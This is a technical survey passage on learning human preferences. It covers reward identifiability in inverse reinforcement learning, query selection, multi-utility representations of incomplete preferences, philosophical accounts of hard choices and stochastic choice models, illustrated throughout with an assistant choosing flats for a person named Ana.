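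An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so a learner with that error could miss one of those squares almost entirely. A learner with an error of 0.27 could tell those squares apart from empty ones. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information about the rewards. But the agent in these simulations always acted optimally, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work when people make mistakes.

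### Why two environments can be enough

If the agent's choices are noisy in a known way, two environments often suffice. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study the agent from the previous section, which maximizes its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. With d states and k actions, there are dk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy gives only d(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves d numbers undetermined, one for the value of each state.

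A choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, which makes the two hard to separate. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities changes how the future affects the choice without changing the immediate reward. Suppose a person can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or paint a room, for a reward of r today and y tomorrow. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the person paints 62% of the time, which means r + 0.9y = 0.5. Both r = −4, y = 5 and r = −1.3, y = 2 fit this equation. If the person has the same rewards but γ = 0.5 and paints 18% of the time, then r + 0.5y = −1.5, and only r = −4, y = 5 satisfies both equations.

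Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given policies from two sufficiently different environments or discount rates, either no reward function fits both, or the reward function is unique up to an added constant. If none fits, the learner can infer that one of its assumptions is false, but not which one.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "sufficiently different" into a condition that is easier to check. The unknowns are the values of the d states in each of the two environments, 2d numbers in total. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation, because the rewards computed from the two policies must be equal. A constant added to the reward can never be determined, so at most 2d − 1 of the equations can be independent. The learner can recover the reward function up to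 that constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank 2d − 1.

When only the discount rate γ differs, the condition depends on whether actions differ enough in their effects. If painting and doing nothing led to the same future, changing γ would not help the learner work out what that future was worth.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. As it approaches, the person's behaviour changes simply because less time remains. Cao and colleagues show that this is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant if the rewards stay the same over time, the learner knows the final reward, and the person can reach every state in a suitable variety of ways.

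These theorems assume perfect data, and small errors can matter a great deal when the environments are similar. With discount rates of 0.90 and 0.50, an error of 0.01 in one of the two painting equations would move the estimate of y by 0.025. With rates of 0.90 and 0.89, the same error would move it by 1. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank is also very sensitive to small errors, so a learner that only has estimated transition probabilities can easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

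The two policies must also come from the same reward function. It is hard to find one person with two discount rates. Two physicians at different hospitals may weigh risk and benefit differently, so pooling their decisions could produce a reward function that describes neither of them.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many agents the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that nobody can influence, such as the weather. Suppose Ana enjoys sunshine. Within any one city, she gets the same amount whichever flat she takes, so an assistant cannot learn from her choice of flat how much she values sunshine. It does not need to know this to book a flat in that city, but it would to help her choose between Lisbon and Bergen.

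### Choosing the next question

Comparisons between two options are easier to arrange than new environments, but each answer gives at most one bit of information, so a learner benefits from choosing its questions carefully. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods pick one question at a time.

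One popular method, volume removal, starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and picks the question whose answer would remove the most probability on average. If P̄₁ and P̄₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over this distribution, the expected amount removed is 1 − P̄₁² − P̄₂², which is largest when both answers are equally likely.

Volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question whose two options are identical, because both answers are equally likely, even though the answer provides no information about the reward. Bıyık proves this and concludes that the method works in practice only because the algorithms that search for questions usually get stuck before they find the true optimum.

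*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward function)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function, and it reflects how hard the person finds the question. So the learner cannot predict the answer to a good question, but the person can give it with confidence.

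The following table compares three questions for Ana. It assumes that every w from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely and that she answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Flats to compare | Learner's uncertainty | Ana's average uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) and an identical flat | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (8, 2) and (2, 8) | 1 bit | 0.76 bits | 0.24 bits |
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 1 bit | 0.55 bits | 0.45 bits |

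Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. Information gain scores the question with the most extreme flats highest, because for most values of w their utilities are far apart, so Ana would rarely make a mistake.

This notion of an easy question depends on Ana having a single w. If she is in case two, she may be unable to choose between a perfectly quiet flat with a terrible commute and the reverse. The formula rates this question the easiest of the three because it treats questions as difficult when the options are close in utility.

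Other kinds of data, such as demonstrations, can reduce the number of questions needed. In Bıyık's simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons located the reward function about as accurately as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a robot arm.

### Do fitted preferences converge to the true one?

So far the learner has assumed that rewards have a particular form or that mistakes follow a particular formula. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) studies what a learner can achieve with much weaker assumptions. The learner asks a person to choose one option from each of a growing number of pairs. At each stage it fits a preference that ranks every option chosen so far at least as high as the one rejected.

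By their theorem, if some permitted preference always fits the person's choices, the fitted preferences converge to a single limit, no matter which fitting preference the learner picks at each stage. If the person chooses according to a permitted preference, the limit is that preference. The questions must involve options that come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the learner must eventually ask about every pair of the options it uses. Each permitted preference must also be locally strict, and the class of permitted preferences must be closed.

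A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′ as close to x and y as we like with x′ strictly better than y′. Ana's preferences in case one are locally strict, because if two flats are equally good, the slightest extra quiet in one makes it better. Total indifference is not locally strict, since no small change creates a preference. The condition matters because a choice of x over y never rules out that the two are equally good, so total indifference would otherwise fit every possible set of choices.

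A class is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of preferences in it. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the person always prefers larger ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), the learner asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. However many questions it asks, some continuous preference fits every answer but ranks 0 above 1. Such a preference differs from the person's only in how it ranks numbers closer to 0 than any the learner has asked about. The complete infinite set of answers would rule out every such preference, but no finite set does.

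Closedness prevents this by limiting how abruptly preferences can change. In many applications, it is enough to assume that more of every good is better and that preferences satisfy a weak form of transitivity. For Ana, the first assumption means that a flat that scores higher on both quiet and commute is always better. The assistant could then learn her ranking without assuming that her utility is a weighted average.

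Chambers and colleagues also prove a version for people who make mistakes. This version assumes only that the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, and that the learner almost never asks about two equally good options. The learner fits the permitted preference that contradicts the fewest choices. Unlike the results for noisy behaviour in the previous section, this doesn't require knowing how often the person errs. The learner recovers the order of the options, but may not recover their utilities.

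### Where the proof uses completeness

Chambers and colleagues define preferences as complete, and the proof that the limit is unique relies on this. Suppose two different permitted preferences, P and Q, both fit all of the person's choices. Then one of them, say P, ranks some option x at least as high as another option y, while Q does not. Because Q is complete, it must rank y above x. Continuity and local strictness then imply that the questions include two options, a and b, where P ranks a above b and Q ranks b above a. The person had to choose between a and b, and either choice contradicts P or Q.

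This argument would fail near the beginning if the preference had a gap. If Q could leave x and y unranked, it might not rank x at least as high as y, but not rank y above x either. The final step needs a different kind of completeness, in which the record of choices contains an answer for every pair. Forced choice guarantees such a record even if the person has no preference.

The theorem therefore applies to any choices that a permitted preference can fit, including those of some people with incomplete preferences. Suppose Ana is in case two and takes the flat with the higher total score whenever she has no preference. She will choose exactly as someone with w = 0.5 would, so the fitted preferences will converge to that person's complete ranking, even though Ana's own is incomplete. Convergence shows that a complete ranking fits her choices, but not that she had a preference behind each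 one.

### Limited questions and wrong models

Real learners can ask only some questions. If all the flats in Ana's city have middling scores, the assistant can estimate w from her choices between them, but only because it assumes that the same weighted average applies to every flat. Without that assumption, those choices would reveal little about extreme flats. Stronger assumptions let a learner ask fewer questions, but they do more damage when they are wrong.

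More data do not necessarily correct a wrong model of behaviour. Bıyık describes a driver who patiently lets another car merge but later, after an aggressive driver cuts in, refuses to give way in a similar situation. A learner that assumes one fixed reward function will treat the change as noise. As data accumulate, it may become more confident in a compromise reward function that fits neither mood. Bıyık instead models the driver as having several reward functions and estimates how experience switches the driver between them. The questions continue from the driver's previous choice, so the learner can observe the switch.

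More data can even lead to worse results. In the simulated reaching task, starting from three demonstrations did worse than starting from one. According to Bıyık, good demonstrations are hard to provide in this task, so the extra ones made the learner more confident in the wrong region.

### Acting on what remains uncertain

If the learner cannot collect more data, it still has to make a decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and act as if it were the truth. They propose choosing the option whose worst loss over the whole feasible set is smallest:

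minimize over x: max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for the decision. The previous section covered only whether an ambiguity was harmless, but this loss also measures how much harm the ambiguity could do.

Suppose Ana's assistant can book A, B or a third flat with scores (4.8, 4.8), and knows only that w is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it books A and w is 0.3, she loses 2.4 compared with B. She loses the same amount if it books B and w is 0.7. The third flat is worth 4.8 at every w, so its worst loss is 6.2 − 4.8 = 1.4. This makes it the robust choice, even though at every w in the range either A or B would be better. An assistant that picked an arbitrary w from the range and acted on it would never book the third flat.

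Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much more Alice values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible range is −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary member of the feasible set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range still includes zero, so the learner does not yet know which policy Alice prefers.

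## What a genuine preference gap is, and whether it could be hidden ignorance

If Ana is in case two, she has no single true reward function for a learner to find. Her preferences still follow a rule, and economists have worked out when an incomplete preference follows a rule of this kind.

### Expected utility without completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its standard axioms, but they thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealization, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory without it. He conceded that other axioms also describe real people badly, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

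Aumann kept a single utility function but required only that if the person prefers x to y, then x has the higher utility. A higher utility no longer implies a preference. For Ana, the function with w = 0.5 works, because any flat that is ahead at every w from 0.3 to 0.7 is also ahead at 0.5. But this function also puts A+ above B, where she has no preference, so it does not show where her gaps are. One theorem in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* is false as stated, but according to Aumann's 1964 correction, it holds when a finite number of linear functions defines the preference, as two do for Ana.

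A multi-utility representation keeps enough functions to show the gaps. McCarthy and colleagues credit the general concept to a 2002 paper by Efe Ok, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the main theorem about it for lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The theorem covers any finite list of flats, and more generally any outcomes that form a compact metric space. It assumes three things about the relation p ≽ q, "p is at least as good as q":

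- Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive.
- Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare (independence).
- If p₁ ≽ q₁, p₂ ≽ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q (continuity).

A preference with these properties has a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

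E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. If the preference is also complete, one function is enough, and the result is ordinary expected utility theory. The formula counts a flat as preferred if it ties at w = 0.3 and has higher utility at every other value of w, but this borderline case doesn't affect the examples here.

The continuity condition is stronger than it may look. Dubra and colleagues left open whether a weaker condition, which concerns only gradual mixtures of fixed lotteries, would be enough. McCarthy and colleagues show that the weaker condition is enough for finitely many outcomes but not for infinitely many.

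Dubra and colleagues also prove that the set U is unique up to a few operations. The preference stays the same if we rescale a function in U, add a constant to it, or include an average of two functions already in U. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same functions from both. For example, averaging Ana's utilities at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 equally gives her utility at w = 0.5, and unequal averages give every other weight in between. The two end points therefore represent her preference as well as the whole range does. Including w = 0.2 as well would change her preference, because at that weight the flat with scores (3, 4) is worth 3.8 and A only 3.2, so she would no longer prefer A to that flat.

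The preference therefore determines which trades Ana would welcome. She would gladly give up as much as 3/7 of a point of commute (about 0.43) for one extra point of quiet, and she would refuse to give up more than 7/3 (about 2.33). Between those two rates she has no preference.

### One set of functions, two meanings

The assistant's feasible reward set in case one and Ana's multi-utility set in case two contain the same functions, one for each w from 0.3 to 0.7. The first set describes what the assistant knows, and the second describes what Ana prefers.

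| | Feasible reward set | Multi-utility set |
|---|---|---|
| Which function is Ana's? | exactly one of them | none of them alone |
| Probability of a function | the chance that it is hers | has no such meaning |
| Removing every w up to 0.5 | the assistant has learned that she prefers A | Ana has changed and now prefers A |
| Removing only w = 0.5 | the assistant has ruled out a tie between A and B | nothing has changed |

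The row on probabilities matters in practice. Suppose the assistant treats every w in the range as equally likely. On average, A+ is then worth 5.5 and B is worth 5, so in case one the assistant should book A+ as a sensible bet about a preference it doesn't know. In case two, the same average is the utility function of a person with w = 0.5, who prefers A+ to B. Ana has no such preference. Averaging over her multi-utility set would replace every gap in her preferences with a preference or indifference.

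Decision-support methods already use sets and rules of both kinds. The "necessary preference" of the first section comes from a set of candidate models, which shrinks as the person makes more statements. Cailloux and Destercke contrast it with outranking methods, which can return "incomparable" even when no information is missing. In their simplified version, one option ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two of three criteria and is not behind by 2 or more on any. Neither of the options (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) ranks at least as high as the other, because the first does at least as well on only one criterion and the second is behind by 2 on the third.

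A learner may also be uncertain about a multi-utility set itself. Suppose Ana is comparing A with a flat that scores (7, 2.5). A is ahead exactly when w is above 1/3. If Ana's range starts at 0.35, she prefers A, and if it starts at 0.3, she has a gap. The assistant can sensibly assign probabilities to the two possibilities and ask questions to find out which is true. A learner that allows for both cases therefore needs probabilities over sets of utility functions, where a set with a single member represents a person with no gaps.

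Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, builds two kinds of objectives for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions. The first is a partial order, in which two outcomes can be incommensurate. Eckersley wants to allow this because existing systems interpret a person's hesitation as either a lack of information or near-equality, when the person may be torn between objectives. The second is an uncertain ordering, which gives the probability that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley notes that one can justify it by assuming a correct complete ranking exists and we just don't know it.

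Eckersley applies both partial orders and probabilities to impossibility theorems from population ethics, in which plausible principles rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose three principles put a above b, b above c, and c above a. Eckersley proves that a partial order must leave at least two comparisons open. Leaving only c and a unranked is not enough, because the first two principles already imply that a is above c. With probabilities, the best a system can do is spread the conflict evenly, so that each principle has a 1/3 chance of being violated. In a circle of n steps, the chances of violation cannot all be below 1/n.

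In the uncertain ordering, at least one of the principles is wrong, and more research might show which. In the partial order, the open comparisons may have no answer. Eckersley's wording sometimes blurs this difference. The paper describes an incommensurate pair as one whose comparison "cannot be known with certainty", and suggests that a system might next ask a human or do research to break the tie. Those are good ways to find an existing answer, but if there is none, they can at most lead someone to create one.

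### Preferring a gamble without preferring any of its prizes

The two sets also differ in what they imply about gambles. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 5 at every w, while the compromise flat from the previous section, with scores (4.8, 4.8), is worth 4.8 at every w. The multi-utility formula therefore implies that Ana prefers the coin toss to the compromise flat. But she prefers neither A nor B to the compromise flat, because A is worth only 3.8 at w = 0.3 and B is worth only 3.8 at w = 0.7.

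Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, objects to preferences like Ana's for the coin toss, because she will end up living in A or B and prefers neither to the compromise flat. Under Lederman's Negative Dominance principle, someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and constructs a consistent theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence.

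The conflict does not arise in case one. A is better than the compromise flat whenever w is above about 0.47, and B is better whenever w is below about 0.53, so at every w Ana prefers at least one of the two flats to the compromise. If she did not know her own w, she could prefer the coin toss because it gives her a chance of the better flat. It is harder to see why she should prefer it when neither flat is better. A defender of the formula can reply that the coin toss has average scores of (5, 5), which are both higher than the compromise's (4.8, 4.8). But this assumes that someone with a gap cares about averages, and Lederman's point is that you can't tell from an average how the good and bad scores go together. The multi-utility formula is one theory of how people with gaps treat risk, and a person could have gaps without following it.

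### The small-improvement argument and the ignorance objection

So far we have stipulated which case Ana is in. The usual argument that real people have gaps builds on the sweetening test. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, presents it with two desserts:

1. To you, right now, apple pie tastes neither better nor worse than lemon sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than pie without.
3. Pie with whipped cream does not taste better than the sorbet.

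The second and third statements together imply that the plain pie and the sorbet don't taste equally good, as in the sweetening test. Neither tastes better, by the first statement, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

The obvious objection is that the person just doesn't know which option is better. The argument depends on the claim that "neither is better", which is stronger than "I can't tell which is better". Suppose Ana has a single weight, w = 0.48, but hasn't worked it out. Then A is worth 4.88, B 5.12 and A+ 5.38, which is an ordinary ranking. But she knows no more about this ranking than the assistant in the first section did. She can tell only that A+ is better than A, so she could mistake her ignorance for a gap.

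The multi-utility theorem makes the objection harder to dismiss. Each function in U agrees with all of the person's "at least as good as" judgements. So we can interpret any incomplete preference that satisfies the theorem's conditions as a complete one that the person has only partly discovered. If Ana knew only that her w was between 0.3 and 0.7, and reported a preference only when she was sure of it, her answers would be the same as in case two for every pair of flats.

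Chang's first reply is that people have authority over some of these questions. If one dessert tasted better to you right now, you would know, unless the difference fell within a small margin of error. If the improvement might fall within that margin, Chang says, it can be made bigger with two dollops of cream and some cinnamon.

A bigger improvement does answer one version of the objection. The first section imagined an Ana who had a single weight but could not notice differences in utility below 0.4. For her, two flats that feel the same can differ by at most 0.4, so an improvement worth more than 0.8 must produce a preference. Raising A to (9, 3) adds 1 at every w. At w = 0.475, the improved flat is worth 5.85 and B is worth 5.15, and she would notice the difference. In case two the gap remains, because at w = 0.3 the improved flat is worth only 4.8 and B is worth 6.2. But a bigger improvement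 doesn't help if Ana has no idea where in the range her weight lies, because any improvement that would leave a real gap in place would also leave her uncertain.

It is also unclear how far first-person authority extends. Ana can taste both desserts before she answers, but a flat's value to her depends on months of living there, and she may be wrong about how much noise will bother her. Chang accepts that this authority doesn't cover many hard choices, and her second reply is that judging them requires practical certainty rather than knowledge. You may not know that you turned off the kitchen lights, but you can be confident enough that going back to check would be irrational. The confidence required rises with the stakes, and is far higher for whether you left a baby in a hot car. Chang argues that we can sometimes be practically certain, in the same way, that neither option is better and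 that they are not equally good.

This shows that a gap does not have to be beyond all doubt. But Ana would have to be confident that neither flat is better for her, which is different from not being confident that either one is. The dessert case makes it plausible that some gaps are real. Chang extends this to careers and other large decisions, which is reasonable but not compelling, because people have the most left to find out about those choices.

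### Four accounts of hard choices

Philosophers mostly discuss whether one option is better than another, while a preference learner estimates which one a person prefers. These questions can have different answers. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) describes a theory by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. Ana could then firmly prefer A even though neither flat is better. The accounts below are relevant to preference learning only to the extent that her preferences follow her judgements of what is better for her.

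On the first account, an apparent preference gap is ignorance. One of the three ordinary answers (better, worse or equal) is true but hard to find. Andersson and Herlitz cite the legal philosopher Donald Regan for the view that epistemic explanations may be enough for at least some alleged cases of incomparability. This account leaves standard decision theory intact and explains why people facing a hard choice often want more information. But it requires an exact exchange rate between quiet and commuting time, or between a career in law and one in music, even when nobody can say what would make that rate correct. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that ignorance is the whole problem. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother, and they think friends or experts could not have told him which duty mattered more.

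Broome's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* attributes hard choices to vagueness. In a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, the first are definitely redder than a reddish orange, the last are definitely not, and some in between are borderline. Broome analyses this vagueness using sharpenings, which are precise ways of drawing the boundary. A statement is definitely true when it is true on every sharpening. If each w is a sharpening of "better for Ana", then one flat is definitely better for her than another when it is better at every w. This gives the multi-utility formula a third meaning, besides those in which the weights are candidates for a hidden truth or parts of a settled preference.

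On this account, it is definitely true that A is either better than B, worse than B or equally good, because at every w, one of these holds. But none of the three is definitely true on its own. Lederman's puzzle also looks less strange, since at every w either A or B is better than the compromise flat.

Broome argues mainly against what he calls hard incommensurateness, where definitely neither option is better and they are definitely not equal. One of his arguments is that hard choices come in degrees. B is ahead of A at half of the weights in Ana's range. If both of B's scores rise by 0.5, it is ahead at about 60% of them, which fits the feeling that it has come closer to being better. If the flats were incommensurate in the hard sense, it would be less clear what had changed.

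Another argument concerns sequences of choices. Suppose Ana turns down A+ for B, and the next day swaps B for A. She ends up with A when she could have had A+. The first choice was a mistake if w is above about 0.46, and the second was a mistake if w is below 0.5, so at every w at least one of them was a mistake. Broome concludes that someone who chooses like this has definitely done something wrong, although it may be indeterminate which choice was the mistake. If the gap is hard, each choice was permissible, and it is difficult to say what she did wrong.

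A third argument, which Broome no longer relies on without qualification, uses the collapsing principle. This says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Where the principle is true, it rules out hard incommensurateness. Luke Elson found a counterexample, in which he prefers large countries for holidays and does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large, but also that China is definitely better than France, and therefore that France is definitely not large. Broome accepts the counterexample but regards it as contrived, and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases.

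In another chapter of the volume, Chang argues that hard choices are not cases of vagueness, because we can settle a borderline case by stipulation but not a hard choice. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can declare that he is, and no question remains. But someone who declares that a career in investment banking is better than one in interior design still faces the question of which is better. This seems to describe accurately how hard choices feel, though a defender of vagueness might say that the feeling only shows how much is at stake.

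Chang's own account is that the options are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Hard Choices*, Chang suggests that a difference in value can have a size and a direction. It has both when one option is better, and neither when the options are equal. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but no direction. The pie and the sorbet, for example, differ in tastiness, but the difference does not favour either.

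Chang uses what Andersson and Herlitz call the chaining argument to show that such options are comparable. In one example, neither a novelist nor a poet seems better. We can imagine a series of slightly worse novelists, ending with one who is clearly worse than the poet, so those two are comparable. If one small step in the series can never make the difference between comparable and incomparable, the original novelist and the poet must be comparable too.

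Philosophers dispute this argument. If flat A's quiet score falls from 8 to 4.6, Ana has no preference between A and B under her formula, but at 4.5 she prefers B. Someone who rejects the argument therefore has to accept that, if her gap is a case of incomparability, a tenth of a point is enough to end it.

Joseph Raz considers the options in the same cases incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. He also argues, without relying on small improvements, that some relationships partly consist in a refusal to trade, so someone who would exchange time with a spouse for money at a certain rate has misunderstood what a marriage is. If a learner kept querying a person for that rate, the queries would be about something the person rejects.

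Chang replies that people often choose rationally in hard cases, and that incomparability cannot explain how. Raz answers that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. Chang objects that if the want is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and that Raz therefore counts it twice. But wants are what a preference learner is meant to learn, so if Ana wants the pear, there is something to learn about her, even if Raz is right that the two fruits are incomparable in value.

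| Account | Is A better, worse or equal? | What inquiry could find |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | yes, one of these is true | which one |
| Vagueness | yes, but none of them is definitely true | where the borderline cases are |
| Parity | no | that the options are on a par |
| Incomparability | no | that no comparison holds |

For someone designing queries, the important difference between the four accounts is that only ignorance implies that there is a ranking of A and B for a good enough question to uncover. The other three disagree about what Ana can do instead. On Broome's account, a sharper standard would settle the matter. Chang thinks Ana can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason for it. If she does, she will later report a preference that she did not have when the assistant first asked.

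### Gaps in taste and gaps in belief

So far, Ana's gaps have come from her tastes, since she knows what each flat is like. People can also lack a preference because they have no settled view of how likely each result is. McCarthy and colleagues use this distinction to sort the economic literature. Truman Bewley's 1986 work concerns gaps in belief, Dubra and colleagues study gaps in taste, and a 2012 paper by Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella covers both. A gap in belief has the same structure as a gap in taste, with a set of probability distributions in place of the set of utilities. The person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

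Suppose Ana has a single weight on quiet, w = 0.62, and is comparing two flats. The first scores 5 for both commute and quiet, so it is worth 5 to her. The second also scores 5 for commute, but it is above an empty shop. If the shop stays empty, the second flat scores 8 for quiet and is worth 6.86. If the shop becomes a bar, the flat scores 2 for quiet and is worth 3.14. The second flat is therefore better exactly when the chance of a bar is below 50%. If all she can say is that the chance is between 30% and 70%, the second flat's expected utility could be anywhere from about 4.3 to 5.7, and she has no preference. A slightly better commute from the first flat would not change this, so she passes the sweetening test for a gap.

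But facts about the world could close this gap. If the city refuses the bar a licence, Ana will prefer the second flat. An assistant that noticed why she was hesitating would do better to look up the licence application than to ask her again which flat she prefers. No such fact would help in case two, where she already knows everything about both flats.

The same distinction complicates the objection that gaps are only hidden ignorance, because ignorance alone does not produce a gap. Suppose Ana does not know her own w but considers every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. If she maximizes expected utility, A and B are each worth 5 to her and A+ is worth 5.5. She will reliably choose A+ over B, even though she would say she doesn't know which suits her better. She is therefore indifferent between A and B under Thornley's definition from the first section, which depends on what a person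 would reliably choose.

Now suppose she cannot settle on probabilities for w either, and her estimate of its average could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, B scores 5.6 and A+ scores 4.9. At 0.6, A+ scores 6.1 and B scores 4.4. So she has no preference between them, and her gap is both genuine and caused by ignorance. It might close if she spent a week in each flat and found out how much the noise bothered her, but a gap in taste would remain.

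## What a learner concludes when people must choose across a gap

What a learner makes of forced choices across a gap depends on how the person picks when she has no preference to guide her.

### A rational person who seems to make mistakes

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, models how people choose across a gap. The person has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, and cannot compare two options when the functions rank them in opposite orders. If she has to choose anyway, she gives ν₁ a weight m and ν₂ a weight 1 − m, and takes the option with the higher weighted total. She never states m, even to herself, and is unlikely to use the same value each time. The model therefore draws a new m for every forced choice from a beta distribution with mean t and strength s, where a larger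 s makes m vary less.

Suppose ν₁ puts option x ahead of y by D₁, and ν₂ puts it ahead by D₂, where a negative number means that x is behind. She picks x when mD₁ + (1 − m)D₂ is above zero. The average of this quantity is tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂. Its standard deviation is τ|D₁ − D₂|, where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s) is approximately the standard deviation of m. When s is large the quantity roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives the paper's Lemma 4:

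P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [tD₁ + (1 − t)D₂] / (τ|D₁ − D₂|) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A common model of human error has the same form but a constant denominator, so every pair is equally noisy, whereas in Lemma 4 the noise depends on the pair. If the two functions disagree about which option is better, D₁ and D₂ have opposite signs and their sizes add up. If the functions agree, the sizes partly cancel.

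Let ν₁ be Ana's utility at w = 0.7 and ν₂ her utility at w = 0.3. Mixing the two gives her utility at every weight in between.

| Pair | Lead at w = 0.7 | Lead at w = 0.3 | Noise, as a multiple of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.4 | −2.4 | 4.8 |
| A over the flat with scores (3, 4) | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| A+ over A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ana will sometimes take A over B and sometimes B over A. She will never reverse her choice on the other two pairs, because one flat in each pair is ahead at every weight. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a fully rational person can look irrational only because the question didn't let her say she couldn't compare the options. An assistant that mistakes such a person for an unreliable chooser may have less reason to defer to her.

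The noise can also be too small to notice. If m averages 0.6 and s is 100, Ana picks A over B about 98% of the time. A learner would infer a firm preference, although A scores lower than B at many of the weights she considers fair. That inference would be nearly right on Thornley's definition, which ties preference to reliable choice, but wrong on the multi-utility definition.

### Three frequencies that do not fit on one scale

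Now suppose Ana draws w uniformly from the whole range, 0.3 to 0.7, each time she has to choose. w then varies too much for the normal approximation, but we can calculate the frequencies directly.

| Choice | Ana makes it when | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | w is above 0.5 | 50% |
| A+ over B | w is above 11/24 | about 60% |
| A+ over A | always | 100% |

A learner that has seen only the first two frequencies can fit the Bradley-Terry model to them exactly. The even split means that A and B have the same reward, and the 60% means that the reward of A+ is higher than that of B by log(0.604/0.396), or about 0.42. A+ is therefore also 0.42 above A, so the model predicts that Ana will take A+ over A about 60% of the time, although she always takes A+.

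A different formula for the noise would not help. If the probability of a choice depends only on the two options' positions on a single scale, then A and B must have the same position, and A+ must be chosen over A as often as over B.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces this pattern to an example that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen published in 1958. The example is the sweetening test with choice frequencies instead of reported preferences.

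Single-scale models imply strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Ana chooses A+ over A every time and A over B half the time, so she would have to choose A+ over B every time. She does so only 60% of the time, which violates strong transitivity but satisfies moderate transitivity. The moderate condition requires only that x beat z more often than the smaller of the two frequencies, or that all three be equal.

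He and Natenzon prove that choices are moderately transitive exactly when they fit the formula

P(x over y) = F( [u(x) − u(y)] / d(x, y) )

where F is an increasing function and d is a distance that measures how different the options are. Lemma 4 has the same shape, with τ|D₁ − D₂| as the distance, except that this distance can be zero for two different options, as it is for A and A+. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) classes every model of He and Natenzon's form as maximally rational for pairwise choices. So inconsistent answers are not in themselves a sign of irrationality.

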